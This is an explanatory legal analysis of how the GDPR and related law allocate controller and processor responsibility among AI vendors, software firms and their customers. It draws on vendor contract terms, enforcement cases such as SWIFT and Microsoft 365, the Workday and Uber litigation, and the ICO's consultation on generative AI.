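Downstream companies pass the vendors' terms on to their customers. When the software company Opendatasoft added OpenAI's technology to its data portals, it told customers that activating the AI functions "implies acceptance of OpenAI as a subcontractor". The German firm BRYTER drafted a supplement, *Addendum Claude* (2026), for customers who use Anthropic's models in its product. Customers of such firms at least learn whose model they are using, which a rejected applicant usually does not. But they have to accept a supplier they never negotiated with or do without it.

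### Who pays under the standard terms

The caps and indemnities show most clearly how the vendors allocate risk. An indemnity is a promise to pay if someone else sues the other party. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, in late 2023 Anthropic followed Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others in offering intellectual property protection for AI outputs. The protection generally did not cover users of free versions, and every vendor's protection had exceptions.

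OpenAI currently lists six exceptions to its indemnity for outputs. It does not pay, for example, if the customer ignored its safety features, or if the claim concerns an output that the customer modified or combined with someone else's product. Anthropic also excludes claims that arise from such combinations. A software firm that builds a CV tool combines the model's outputs with other software, so the indemnity may not cover its product. Both vendors' indemnities concern intellectual property, and neither vendor promises to pay if a model discriminates against job applicants.

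Customers also indemnify the vendors. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customer must cover third-party claims related to the customer's application, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic asks its customers to cover claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks its rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law. Because every CV is an input, that exception is important in a discrimination case.

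Suppose the developer in the CV example used OpenAI's May 2025 wording, and the software firm paid it €40,000 over the past year. The model unfairly marks down 100 applicants, and a court awards each of them €2,000. If they recover the €200,000 from the firm, and the firm then proves that the developer broke the contract without gross negligence, the cap limits what the firm can claim:

€200,000 − €40,000 = €160,000 left with the firm

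If the applicants instead win the same sum from the developer, the developer can ask the firm for all €200,000, because the claim relates to the firm's application. Either way, the firm bears most of the loss, even if the fault arose in training. The GDPR does not expressly address whether a cap can limit a company's claim under Article 82(5) for the other side's share. A court might refuse to enforce such terms, but a small firm would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

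### What studies of contracts have found

The GDPR also requires certain content in a data processing agreement, and many agreements lack it. For *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (2022), Amaral, Azeem and colleagues worked with lawyers from Linklaters to extract 45 requirements from the regulation. They collected 54 real agreements, using 24 to develop software that checks for missing terms and 30 to test it. They compared the software's results with the work of independent annotators, who had reviewed all 7,048 statements in the 30 test agreements.

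The 30 agreements contained 750 violations. Since each agreement faced 45 requirements, that is a large share:

750 ÷ (30 × 45) = 750 ÷ 1,350 ≈ 56%

The average agreement failed 25 of the 45 requirements. The software found 618 of the violations and raised 76 false alarms. It took about two and a half minutes to check an agreement that takes an expert half an hour, so a company with hundreds of suppliers could use it as a first check.

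The 56% figure may overstate the problem. A missing contact detail or a clause that covers only part of a requirement can count as a violation. The agreements are also at least four years old, and they were not chosen to represent AI vendors. More importantly for the question of roles, the person who runs the software enters the names of the controller and processor. The software checks whether the agreement contains the promises a processor should make, but a vendor could meet all 45 requirements and still be a controller in fact.

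ConductAtlas' more recent *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* finds clauses excluding such damages on 281 of 343 platforms, or 82%. The count was done by machine and includes many companies outside AI, so it mainly shows that AI vendors follow normal practice in online services. In June 2026, ConductAtlas also published an analysis of 872 provisions from eight AI platforms, which argues that a vendor's terms become the terms under which its customers' products operate. The companies' own documents support this, at least for changes, barred uses and subprocessors.

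### What contracts do better than a role test

A contract can specify in advance what each party must do, whereas a company relying on a role test learns which duties it had only after the event or, at best, after careful legal advice. The GDPR requires a processor to report a data breach to its customer "without undue delay", while Anthropic promises to do so within 48 hours of becoming aware of it. A retailer that may itself have only 72 hours to inform the regulator can plan around that deadline. Anthropic also promises to delete customers' data within 30 days of the end of the contract, with a few exceptions.

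Contracts can also change the facts that the functional test examines. A vendor that agrees not to train on customers' content gives up a purpose of its own, and the customer can sue if the vendor breaks that promise. Such a promise protects applicants better than a dispute about labels after the vendor has used their CVs.

Liability caps also have a legitimate purpose. A developer that earns €40,000 a year from a customer can't know how many people the customer will rank or what it will do with the results. If the developer faced unlimited claims from that customer, it would charge much more or refuse to supply recruitment tools. The software firm knows its own product better and can insure it. This argument is weaker when the fault is in the model itself, because the firm is then insuring something it can neither inspect nor repair.

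Some contractual duties apply where the GDPR gives the vendor little or no role. A customer can run Mistral's products on its own servers, where the vendor may never handle the personal data. Mistral AI's separate terms for this arrangement require customers with a usage limit to report their use every quarter. The published terms mostly protect Mistral's income, but the parties could use the same kind of clause to require warnings about known biases. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral's product terms also require customers to report serious incidents within 48 hours. When one customer reports a failure, the developer can correct the model for all customers.

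The GDPR also requires a processor to allow audits, and the contract settles how they work. All three vendors generally limit a customer to one audit a year and make the customer pay for it. Mistral AI has the strictest rules on visits to its premises. The customer must first show that documents are not enough, give 90 days' notice and agree with Mistral on the auditor. A vendor with thousands of customers needs some such limits. But the audits concern compliance with the data processing agreement, so a retailer could pay a lot for one and still not learn why the model ranks women lower. The written agreements that Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require could cover such questions for high-risk systems.

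### What contracts cannot do

None of these terms binds the applicant, who never agreed to them. A liability cap in a contract between a developer and a software firm doesn't reduce what she can claim under Article 82 of the GDPR.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies the same principle to defective products. Article 15 bars companies from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability under the directive to an injured person. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive it replaces already had this rule. The main change for AI vendors is that the new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

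The liability cap in Anthropic's standard terms extends to "strict product liability" (liability without proof of fault), as far as the law permits. The cap may still apply to a business customer, but not to a patient injured by a defective AI product. She can claim from the manufacturer of the product and from the manufacturer of a defective component, which could be the company that trained the model.

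The directive helps rejected job applicants much less. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim, so an applicant who lost only the chance of a job would have to rely on the GDPR or equality law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for that product.

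Even here, companies can use contracts to divide the cost of compensation among themselves. If a very small or small company supplies defective software as a component, the manufacturer of the finished product can agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from it. The injured person can still claim the full sum from the manufacturer. This is a better use of a contract than a processor label that doesn't match the facts, because it doesn't reduce what the injured person can recover.

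## Investigations and lawsuits that compared a label with the facts

A wrong processor label can go unnoticed for years. The people whose data the vendor handles rarely see the contract, and the companies that signed it have little reason to question the label. In the disputes described here, a newspaper report, a complaint, a lawsuit or a regulator's own unresolved concerns led an authority or a court to compare a company's stated role with what it did.

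### SWIFT and two opposite answers

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It handled 2.5 billion messages in 2005, each containing personal data such as the names of the payer and the payee. It kept copies for 124 days at two centres, one in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served the American centre with subpoenas, which are binding orders to hand over information. SWIFT had complied with 64 of them by the time the *New York Times* revealed the arrangement in June 2006.

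SWIFT called itself a processor. It argued in *Submits comprehensive legal rebuttal to Belgian Privacy Commission* that it only transmitted messages on the banks' instructions, did not know the banks' customers and did not access the data in the messages. Some national authorities had relied on SWIFT's description of itself when they authorised banks to process data, so the label had misled regulators as well as the public.

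The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, examined SWIFT's role in *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006). It set aside the word "subcontractor", which the contracts may have used, and asked what SWIFT's managers could decide without the banks. They could change services, set the form and content of payment orders, choose where to put the operating centres, and rewrite the contracts. They had also negotiated with the US Treasury over its subpoenas and deliberately kept this from the banks. The Working Party concluded that SWIFT was a controller, both for its ordinary message service and for the transfers to the Treasury.

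The Article 29 Working Party held SWIFT and the banks jointly responsible, with SWIFT bearing the primary responsibility. The banks shared responsibility because they had founded SWIFT as a cooperative, some of them sat on its board, and they could have sent payment messages by other means. SWIFT had also told customers in its data retrieval policy that it might disclose messages in response to a subpoena.

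The immediate remedy was weak. The Working Party could only advise, and it called on SWIFT and the banks to end the illegal situation without delay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*, the Belgian authority had already found a violation in September 2006 but did not call for immediate legal action, and Belgium's prime minister said his government would not go to court to stop the transfers.

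SWIFT complained that the authorities had classified it without hearing its side. The Belgian authority then opened a formal procedure in May 2007, which the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Beslissing van 9 december 2008* (2008) describes. The authority heard SWIFT, visited its headquarters, held six more meetings and gave its lawyers access to the file. It also acknowledged that in 2006 it had not known some relevant facts, or had not given them their proper weight.

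The authority eventually reached nearly the opposite result. According to *SWIFT receives clean bill of health* (Van Overstraeten and Cumbley, 2009), it divided the service into separate operations. The banks were the controllers when they created messages and sent them across the network. When SWIFT checked, stored and forwarded messages, it acted as the "de facto delegate" of its users, who were together the controller. SWIFT was a controller only when it extracted and anonymised data for statistics. The authority found no serious or repeated violation.

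Van Overstraeten represented SWIFT in the case, so his approval is unsurprising, but Hunton & Williams' *European Privacy & E-Commerce Alert* (2009) describes the same division of roles. It also notes that the authority had introduced a new concept in data protection law, and that SWIFT's voluntary improvements influenced the outcome. These included a Swiss centre for messages within Europe and a full-time privacy officer.

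The 2008 decision used a better method, because it assessed each operation separately and drew on more evidence. Its conclusion about the transfers to the Treasury is harder to accept. SWIFT had to obey the subpoenas, but it also chose to negotiate the terms and not to tell its customers, whereas a delegate would normally inform the people it acts for.

The National Bank of Belgium told the Belgian Privacy Commission that doubt about who was responsible was unacceptable. Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B International E-news, Issue 62* reported fears that the Working Party's approach could disrupt ordinary outsourcing contracts, but a partner at the law firm that represented SWIFT supplied the item. The fear still had some basis, because many large suppliers choose their own security standards and draft their own terms. The EDPB later made clear that neither practice is enough to make a supplier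 a controller.

### Microsoft 365 at the European Commission

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data under a separate regulation, whose definitions of controller and processor closely follow the GDPR's. In May 2021, days after the European Commission signed a new licence agreement with Microsoft, the EDPS began to investigate the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 office software. The EDPS had examined an earlier agreement in 2019 and 2020 and thought the Commission had not dealt with several of its main concerns.

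Under the contract, Microsoft processed personal data for its own "business operations" on behalf of the customer. The contract listed six such purposes, including forecasting sales and calculating its employees' commissions. Taken literally, this made Microsoft the Commission's processor even when it used the data for its own business.

Microsoft first argued that it used only anonymous statistics for these purposes. If the data were not personal, the GDPR would not apply to them and nobody would be their controller or processor. At a hearing in October 2023, Microsoft gave the example of a monthly count of the Commission's staff who had used Teams, its chat and video-call program. The EDPS (2024) rejected the argument because Microsoft kept the underlying logs, as well as tables that linked the codes in them to named users. Microsoft had pointed out that its own rules forbade staff to re-identify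 anyone, but the EDPS replied that such a ban would be unnecessary if re-identification were impossible.

The logs recorded what individual users did, so Microsoft was processing personal data when it calculated a single total for thousands of users. It is debatable whether the total is also personal data just because the logs still exist, but someone had to be the controller of the calculation either way. An AI developer that counts how many CVs each customer submits is in a similar position if it takes the numbers from logs about identifiable people.

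The EDPS then considered who decided on this processing. The contract did not specify which types of data Microsoft could use for which purpose, so Microsoft chose them. The EDPS also reasoned that the Commission could not be responsible for how Microsoft paid its staff or prepared its forecasts. Two statements by Microsoft counted against the processor label. It had acknowledged that it accepted a controller's responsibilities for such processing in general, although it let customers treat it as a processor. It had also said that a proposed amendment to the contract would only record what it was "already doing in practice", which suggested that it had changed its processing before the Commission agreed to this.

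Microsoft objected that a supplier does not become a controller because some of the processing also serves its own interest, and that the Commission had determined the essential purposes. The EDPS answered that a controller must determine all the purposes, since only the means can be divided into essential and non-essential. Microsoft also defended its general wording as market practice for cloud services. *European Data Protection Supervisor decision on Microsoft 365* (Kowalski and Crockford, 2024) reports the EDPS's reply that being widespread does not make a practice lawful.

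In March 2024, the EDPS found that Microsoft was a controller for all four of the business purposes that remained after the amendment. It reasoned that Microsoft was also a controller for the processing involved in the service itself, because the Commission's instructions were so vague that they let Microsoft determine the purposes and means. A vague contract can therefore make a vendor a controller despite the label in the contract, even if the vendor has no plan to exploit the data.

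One finding concerned Microsoft's use of AI in the service, which the contract did not mention. Kowalski and Crockford note that the EDPS considered a purpose insufficiently specified if the contract leaves this out. Suppose an update adds a language model to a retailer's HR software, but the contract still describes the service as "applicant management". By this reasoning, the retailer has not properly specified the processing, which weakens the vendor's claim to be acting on the retailer's instructions.

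The EDPS had found that the vendor, Microsoft, was a controller, but it directed its remedies at the customer, the Commission. According to the EDPS's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), it reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to bring its use of the software into line with the rules. By then, the Commission also had to stop data flows to Microsoft companies and their subprocessors in countries outside the European Economic Area that the EU had not formally found to protect data adequately. The EDPS supervises only EU bodies, so it left Microsoft's compliance with the GDPR to the national authorities.

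In May 2024, the Commission and Microsoft both asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*. Meanwhile, the Commission renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. In July 2025, Wiewiórowski (2025) told the Commission in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* that it was now "in control" of what happened when it used the software. The contract now specified the types of data and the purposes, and it bound Microsoft's affiliates and subprocessors to the Commission's instructions. Microsoft had also moved more of its processing into the EU.

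The case therefore led to changes in both the contract and actual practice, which made the processor label more accurate. Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, did not say in his letter whether Microsoft was still a controller when it calculated commissions or prepared forecasts. He also accepted some measures that the parties had scheduled but not yet carried out.

PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* criticised the closure because a director of Microsoft France, testifying a month earlier, had given no guarantee against access by US authorities. That criticism is relevant to the EDPS's findings on disclosure to foreign governments, but has little to do with who decided the purposes of the processing.

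### A pupil who was sent back to the school

Schools have much less bargaining power than the Commission. In June 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed two complaints on behalf of a pupil whose school used Microsoft 365 Education. Under Microsoft's terms, the school was the controller and Microsoft the processor. Microsoft therefore referred a request for the pupil's data to the school, but the school could see little of what Microsoft collected.

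In October 2025, the Austrian data protection authority found that Microsoft had violated the pupil's right of access. Controllers must fulfil this right, so the authority had to decide whether Microsoft was a controller despite being labelled a processor. It ordered Microsoft to provide the data and explain vague purposes such as "business modelling". Microsoft had also argued that its Irish subsidiary was responsible, but the authority found that the American parent made the relevant decisions. In January 2026, a second decision found that Microsoft had placed tracking cookies on the pupil's device without valid consent. Austrian law allows appeals against such decisions to the Federal Administrative Court.

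Under the label, the school had to answer without the information it needed, and Microsoft, which had that information, denied that it had a duty to answer. A rejected job applicant could face the same problem if she asked the retailer why the tool ranked her last and the retailer could only forward her question to a vendor that called itself a processor.

The Austrian remedy suited the problem better than the EDPS's, because the Austrian authority could give orders to the company that held the data. But a first decision on one pupil's complaint took sixteen months, and the pupil needed a specialist organisation to bring the complaint.

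### Workday and the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday, but not the employers, in a federal court in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

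Workday described itself as a software vendor whose customers make the hiring decisions. American discrimination laws mainly bind employers but also cover their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's case to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers using its software. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some applicants and rejected others, which, if true, meant that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring. She dismissed his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it found jobs for people.

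The judge distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants. The employer sets the spreadsheet's filter and the program only applies it, so the spreadsheet company takes no part in the choice. According to Mobley, Workday's tools did some of the choosing. The test therefore depends on what the product does, whatever the contract calls its seller.

In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged forty and over could join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. The order did not settle whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was the employers' agent, because at these stages the judge was deciding whether the claims could proceed, largely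 on the basis of Mobley's account.

The American agency theory has an advantage over the GDPR's test because it can make a vendor liable for acting only on a customer's behalf, which limits the vendor's liability under the GDPR. A software firm that ranks CVs for a fee and keeps no data could therefore be an agent, although it is hard to treat as a controller.

The theory is less likely to cover the developer of the underlying model. The retailer delegates screening to the software firm, which buys access to a general-purpose model. The developer may not know that its model is being used to screen CVs, so it is probably more like the spreadsheet company in the judge's comparison. If the model caused the bias, the software firm could be liable to the applicants and would depend on its contract with the developer to recover any of the money.

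### What employment law has learned

Courts have let facts override contracts for far longer in employment disputes. A business saves money if the people who work for it are self-employed, because it usually owes them neither a minimum wage nor paid holiday. It also tends to write the contract. The UK Supreme Court ruled on such a contract in February 2021, in *Uber BV v Aslam*.

Uber's documents presented each driver as an independent business that sold rides to passengers, with Uber as a booking agent. The drivers claimed to be "workers", a category in UK law between employees and the self-employed. The Court looked at how the service operated. Uber set the fares and imposed the terms. It monitored how often drivers refused trips, and could log them off for refusing too many or remove them for poor ratings. It also restricted contact between driver and passenger to what the trip required,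 which made it hard for drivers to build up their own customers.

The judges ruled unanimously for the drivers. They explained that the rights came from legislation meant to protect people with little bargaining power, so a court should not start with a document the stronger party wrote. The same reasoning supports a functional test in data protection, where the people the law protects have not even signed the contract.

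In response to the ruling, Uber announced in March 2021 that it would treat its more than 70,000 UK drivers as workers and give them holiday pay, a pension and at least the minimum wage. But it applied the ruling only in part. It counted working time from the moment a driver accepted a trip, although the Court had also counted time spent logged in and ready to accept one.

A company can also change its arrangements so that the facts fit the label. In November 2023, the same court held that Deliveroo's delivery riders were not in an employment relationship for the purpose of trade union rights, mainly because they were free to send someone else in their place. Deliveroo had added this right to a new contract shortly before the dispute was heard, but the lower tribunal had found that the right was genuine and that some riders used it. An AI vendor's promise not to train on customers' data can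 similarly help the facts fit the label if the vendor keeps it.

Lawsuits of this kind are slow, and the worker has to bring the case. Some legislators have therefore turned to rebuttable presumptions. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who work through apps, the law presumes an employment relationship if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, and the platform must prove otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it is too early to measure its effect. When the Commission proposed it in 2021, it forecast that between 1.7 and 4.1 million people could be reclassified as workers.

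Spain has presumed since August 2021 that delivery riders who work under a platform's direction are employees. Deliveroo left the country a few months later, partly because of this rule and partly because its market share there was small. Its competitor Glovo kept using self-employed riders despite large fines, and announced only in December 2024 that it would change its model. A presumption makes a case easier to win, but a company with enough money can still resist it for years.

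California introduced a broad presumption of employee status in January 2020. Economists at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, estimated in 2024 that self-employment in the affected occupations fell by about 10.5% and overall employment by about 4.4%, so the self-employed had not simply become employees. These figures are uncertain because the pandemic began weeks after the law took effect. They still point to a real risk that some AI developers would refuse to supply models for recruitment if a rule made them responsible for every recruitment tool built on their models.

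The comparison with AI is limited. An employment dispute usually has two sides, and the law is meant to protect one of them. An AI product may involve four or five companies, all of them businesses, while the person who needs protection is not a party to any of the contracts, so it would be unclear which company a presumption should apply to. The evidence also differs. Drivers can testify about fares and penalties because they experience them every day, but neither the applicant nor the retailer can observe why a model gave a CV a low score.

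Data protection law already has something like a presumption, because a controller must be able to prove that it complies. The EDPS relied on this duty when it received incomplete information about how Microsoft turned its logs into statistics. It held that the Commission had to show that the data were anonymous and had not done so. This helped the EDPS reach a decision despite the missing evidence. But it put the burden on the customer, which had to obtain the information from Microsoft, whereas the Platform Work Directive puts the burden on the platform, which already has the information.

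### What the cases can and can't prove

The table sets out the results and how long they took.

| Case | Stated role | Result | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Processor | Joint controller in 2006; mostly the banks' delegate in 2008 | Calls to comply, then no further action | 5 months from the press reports to the Working Party's opinion; 2 more years to the Belgian decision |
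| Microsoft 365 at the Commission | Microsoft as processor | Microsoft a controller for its business purposes and, through vague instructions, for parts of the service | Reprimand and orders to the Commission | 34 months to the decision; 16 more to closure |
| Microsoft 365 Education | Microsoft as processor | Microsoft owed the pupil access to the data | Order to Microsoft | 16 months to the first decision |
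| *Mobley v. Workday* | Software vendor | Possibly the employers' agent | None by May 2025 | 17 months to the ruling on agency |
| *Uber v Aslam* | Booking agent for independent drivers | Drivers were workers | Minimum wage and holiday pay | 52 months from the first tribunal ruling to the Supreme Court's |

These cases show that a stated role can be wrong even when large organisations with good lawyers have agreed to it. It is unclear from them how often this happens, because nobody has a reason to investigate a processor that does what its contract describes. People complain about contracts that look suspicious, and authorities with small budgets choose cases where they expect to find a problem.

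Suppose 10,000 companies use AI vendors that call themselves processors, and 300 of those labels are wrong. Authorities investigate 20 of the contracts and find that 15 have the wrong label. Someone who read only the decisions would see a failure rate of 75%, while the true rate is 3%. The other 285 wrong labels would remain in use, unchecked. Published cases can therefore overstate both how often labels are wrong and how thorough enforcement is.

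The SWIFT case also shows that the functional test can be hard to rely on. The Belgian authority assessed the company twice in little over two years and gave it a different role each time. The change came partly from better evidence and partly from SWIFT's reforms, but a bank that had reorganised its compliance around the first assessment would have had to start again. Treacy, a data protection lawyer, wrote after the SWIFT opinion that telling controllers from processors in practice was "fraught with difficulty".

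The delays harm some people more than others. Uber's drivers could still claim money for past work when the Supreme Court ruled. A pupil may have left school before an authority orders a company to explain what it did with the pupil's data, and a rejected applicant can't get a job that someone else has held for three years. Identifying the companies' roles correctly helps pupils and applicants most when they make their first request, because the roles determine which company has to answer.

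Investigators also needed facts that only the vendor could supply, such as SWIFT's correspondence with the US Treasury or the design of Microsoft's logs. A retailer can demand such material only if its contract gives it the right to. An authority with investigative powers can therefore apply a functional test much more effectively than a customer can before signing.

A slow case can still help people who took no part in it. The Commission negotiates with Microsoft as lead buyer for the EU's institutions and agencies, so clearer terms in that agreement can benefit bodies that could not have obtained them alone. Small companies that buy AI services have no such lead buyer, so they would get the same improvement only if the vendor changed its standard terms.

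## How data protection authorities apply the test to AI, and how industry replied

Investigations take years and settle the role of one company at a time, so several data protection authorities have published guidance on how the GDPR's test applies to AI. Companies can use it to work out their roles before anyone complains. The UK's ICO has gone furthest. In August 2024, it opened a consultation on who controls what when one company uses another's generative model (a model that produces text, images or other content), and suggested that many vendors were wrong to call themselves processors. The technology companies that replied mostly disagreed.

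### Choices the developer has already made

The ICO looks for whoever takes the "overarching decisions" about processing, such as which types of data to use and where to get them. A law firm that uses a language model to summarise documents clearly decides the purpose, which is to solve a business problem, and the context, which is internal work with clients' papers. It is less clear that the firm decides how the processing works, especially if the model is closed-access and the developer reveals little about it.

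Before the law firm became its customer, the developer chose the training data, the architecture, the learning settings and the safeguards, such as those against the model repeating personal data it memorised in training. The ICO considers the choice of training data more important for language models than for simpler systems, because training data has more influence on the behaviour of deep neural networks (software made of many layers of adjustable calculations). A customer that can't see or change this data therefore has little control over the model's accuracy or bias. How the developer releases the model also affects the risk that memorised personal data will leak to its customers' own customers.

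The ICO concludes that such decisions can "to some degree, pre-determine the means" of later processing. It says a customer that is the sole controller only on paper has two options. The customer can ask the developer for enough information to make real decisions, or it can recognise that it lacks control over part of the processing and identify the developer as a controller or joint controller of that part.

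This argument is convincing on means but weaker on purposes. A developer whose training text taught the model to mark down career gaps has influenced how the CV tool works. That doesn't mean it has decided why a retailer ranks its applicants, and joint control requires a joint decision on both purposes and means. The ICO says that developers and their customers will often have "shared objectives", but it gives no example of one. Under the EDPB's general guidelines, the developer's fee would not count as a shared objective.

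In the ICO's analysis, a developer can have one of three relations to a customer's processing:

- It is a joint controller if both companies take part in deciding how and why each operation happens.
- It is a processor if it acts on the instructions of someone who can influence both purposes and means. In practice, the ICO thinks this may be possible where the developer tells the customer enough about the processing to let it verify compliance.
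- It has no role if it has merely produced something that the customer uses in its own processing.

The condition on the second relation is unusual because the GDPR's definition of a processor does not mention how much the customer knows. The ICO's example of the third relation is also odd. It suggests that a developer may have no role because it trained the model without personal data, but such a developer may still later handle the customer's data on its servers.

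### The ICO's table for a closed-access model

In the ICO's main example, a developer trains a base model, sells access to it and builds its own consumer products on it. A customer wants the developer to fine-tune a version on data about the customer's own clients. The table follows the ICO's eight steps.

| Step | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer collects data for training and fine-tuning | Developer is the controller | It alone decides purposes and means |
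| 2. The developer trains the base model | Developer is the controller | As in step 1 |
| 3. The developer fine-tunes the model on its own data | Developer is the controller | As in step 1 |
| 4. The developer builds a consumer app on the result | Developer is the controller | As in step 1 |
| 5. The customer sends its clients' data to the developer for fine-tuning | Customer is the controller; developer is most likely a processor | The customer decides why and how, and can verify the developer's guarantees |
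| 6. The developer fine-tunes a version for the customer | Either customer as controller and developer as processor, or joint controllers | The result depends on whether the customer has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions |
| 7. The developer runs this version on its own cloud for the customer | The same two outcomes as in step 6 | As in step 6 |
| 8. The developer trains the base model again on what people typed into the customer's version | Developer is a separate controller, if it may do this at all | Later training is a different purpose |

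Industry accepts the first four rows. In the fifth, the developer is a processor only if it really acts for the customer and the customer can check that it complies with the law.

The sixth row is harder because the answer depends on how much influence the customer has over the fine-tuning. If the software firm in the CV example selects the past applications, decides what the model should learn from them and tests the result before accepting it, the firm has meaningful influence and the developer is a processor. If the developer instead offers only an upload button and returns a finished model, the ICO would probably consider the two joint controllers, because their purposes and means are "inextricably linked" in the outcome. The customer remains responsible because the fine-tuning still serves its purpose, and the developer becomes responsible as well.

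The seventh row covers running the model, the step that matters most to a job applicant because it is when the model processes her CV. The ICO repeats the two outcomes it gives for fine-tuning and adds no separate test for this step. A firm that had a lot of influence over fine-tuning could have very little once the model is in use, for instance if the developer can change the safety filters overnight.

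The eighth row's rule on reusing data depends on the developer's role in the sixth row. If the developer fine-tuned as a processor, it can train its base model on people's inputs only if the customer agrees to hand over the data, with each company acting as a separate controller. If the developer and customer were joint controllers of the fine-tuning, the developer is the sole controller of the later training but still needs a data-sharing arrangement with the customer.

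Linking the eighth row to the seventh would make more sense. People type their data into the model while it is running, so what the developer may do with that data should depend on its role at that stage. The ICO doesn't explain what happens if the developer was a processor for the fine-tuning but is a joint controller when it runs the model.

The table also covers only two companies, but the CV tool involves three. If the software firm is the retailer's processor, it needs the retailer's agreement to let the developer train on applicants' CVs, and the retailer may have no contract with the developer.

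### Finished copies and open weights

The ICO reaches different results when the developer supplies a copy of the model instead of running it. In its second example, a company buys an off-the-shelf copy and combines it with other systems to build a public search application. The buyer is the sole controller when it builds the application and when it trains its own model on people's queries. The developer is the controller for the original training, and could also be one when it sells the copy, but only if the model contains personal data. The developer therefore has to examine whether someone could identify people from the model.

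A consultant in the same example analyses the mood of users' queries. The consultant is a processor if the buyer gives it proper instructions, but could be a joint controller if the instructions are so general that it must rely heavily on its own judgement. The EDPS used similar reasoning about vague instructions against Microsoft.

The ICO prefers the term "open-access" to "open-source", and it treats open and closed as the ends of a spectrum. At the most open end, anyone can download the weights and change the model fundamentally on their own computers. Someone who does so probably sets purposes independently of the developer and is therefore a separate controller. The ICO does not expect joint control here, although the developer chose this model's training data and architecture too. Predetermining the means in this way therefore can't fully explain joint control in the closed-access case.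 The developer of a closed-access model also stays involved, by running the model and deciding what customers may see and change.

Once a developer publishes a model, it can't take it back, others may remove the model's security measures, and people may lose control over any of their data that it contains. If the developer can't erase or anonymise such data before publication, the ICO recommends "structured access", for example through an online interface with technical restrictions. This is sound advice, but following it moves the developer towards the closed end of the spectrum, where the ICO thinks joint control is more likely. A developer that keeps control of its model to protect people could therefore take on more responsibility than one that publishes the weights.

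### Sixteen responses

The consultation drew 16 responses, according to the ICO's outcome report, *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*. Five came from technology companies, four from industry groups, two from law firms and one from the creative industries. Seven respondents used the ICO's survey and the other nine sent emails. Of the seven who used the survey, five agreed with the ICO's analysis.

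Five out of seven is 71%, but this figure reveals very little about industry opinion. The ICO did not publish a count of agreement among the nine who wrote by email. The overall share could therefore lie anywhere between these values:

5 ÷ 16 ≈ 31% if all nine disagreed

14 ÷ 16 ≈ 88% if all nine agreed

Even a complete count would cover only organisations that chose to reply. Thousands of companies that buy access to models did not, so the arguments are more useful than the percentages.

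Developers accepted that they are controllers when they develop a model. Technology companies and trade bodies generally argued that developers have too little influence over a customer's use of the model to be controllers at that stage, and are processors instead. Some respondents, including two developers, conceded that joint control may exist in some situations but argued that customers usually have entirely separate purposes.

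A trade body warned that the stronger party in a joint arrangement could push its duties onto the weaker one, and that people might wait longer for copies of their data. One technology company argued that joint control creates confusion, and preferred contracts that clearly define roles and liabilities. Such contracts would suit developers, who usually write them. The trade body's concern about bargaining power applies to these contracts at least as much as to joint control.

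The ICO kept its position, replying that joint controllers need not share every duty equally and that no contract between them overrides the facts. It also rejected the argument that a developer who uses a customer's data to improve its own models remains a processor because the customer benefits too. The ICO is clearly right here, since almost any supplier could claim that its customers benefit when its product improves.

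In the same document, the ICO says that, given many of the practices it saw, developers of closed-access models are unlikely to be processors when customers use those models. This is firmer than the table, where processor is one of two possible roles. Many respondents asked for more practical examples. The ICO gave none in its reply but invited further discussion, so a customer still can't tell how much influence is "meaningful".

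### The case for the customer as controller

The most detailed reply available is *Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a privacy think tank funded by a law firm and corporate members. CIPL agrees with the ICO that facts rather than contracts should determine who the controller is, and argues that this is usually the customer on the facts.

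According to CIPL, customers choose what to use a model for, judge whether it is suitable, and decide whether to put personal data into it or fine-tune it. The developer often does not know why a customer processes data. In one example, a developer trains a language model on public data and licenses it to a company that had no part in the training. The company then adds other personal data and builds the model into its own products. CIPL considers them separate controllers, one after the other, because they made no decisions together.

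The example is convincing, but the ICO reached much the same result for an off-the-shelf copy of a model. The ICO and CIPL disagree mainly about models that the developer runs on its own servers. CIPL thinks the developer could be a processor for the inputs and outputs of these models, as with other software that companies rent online.

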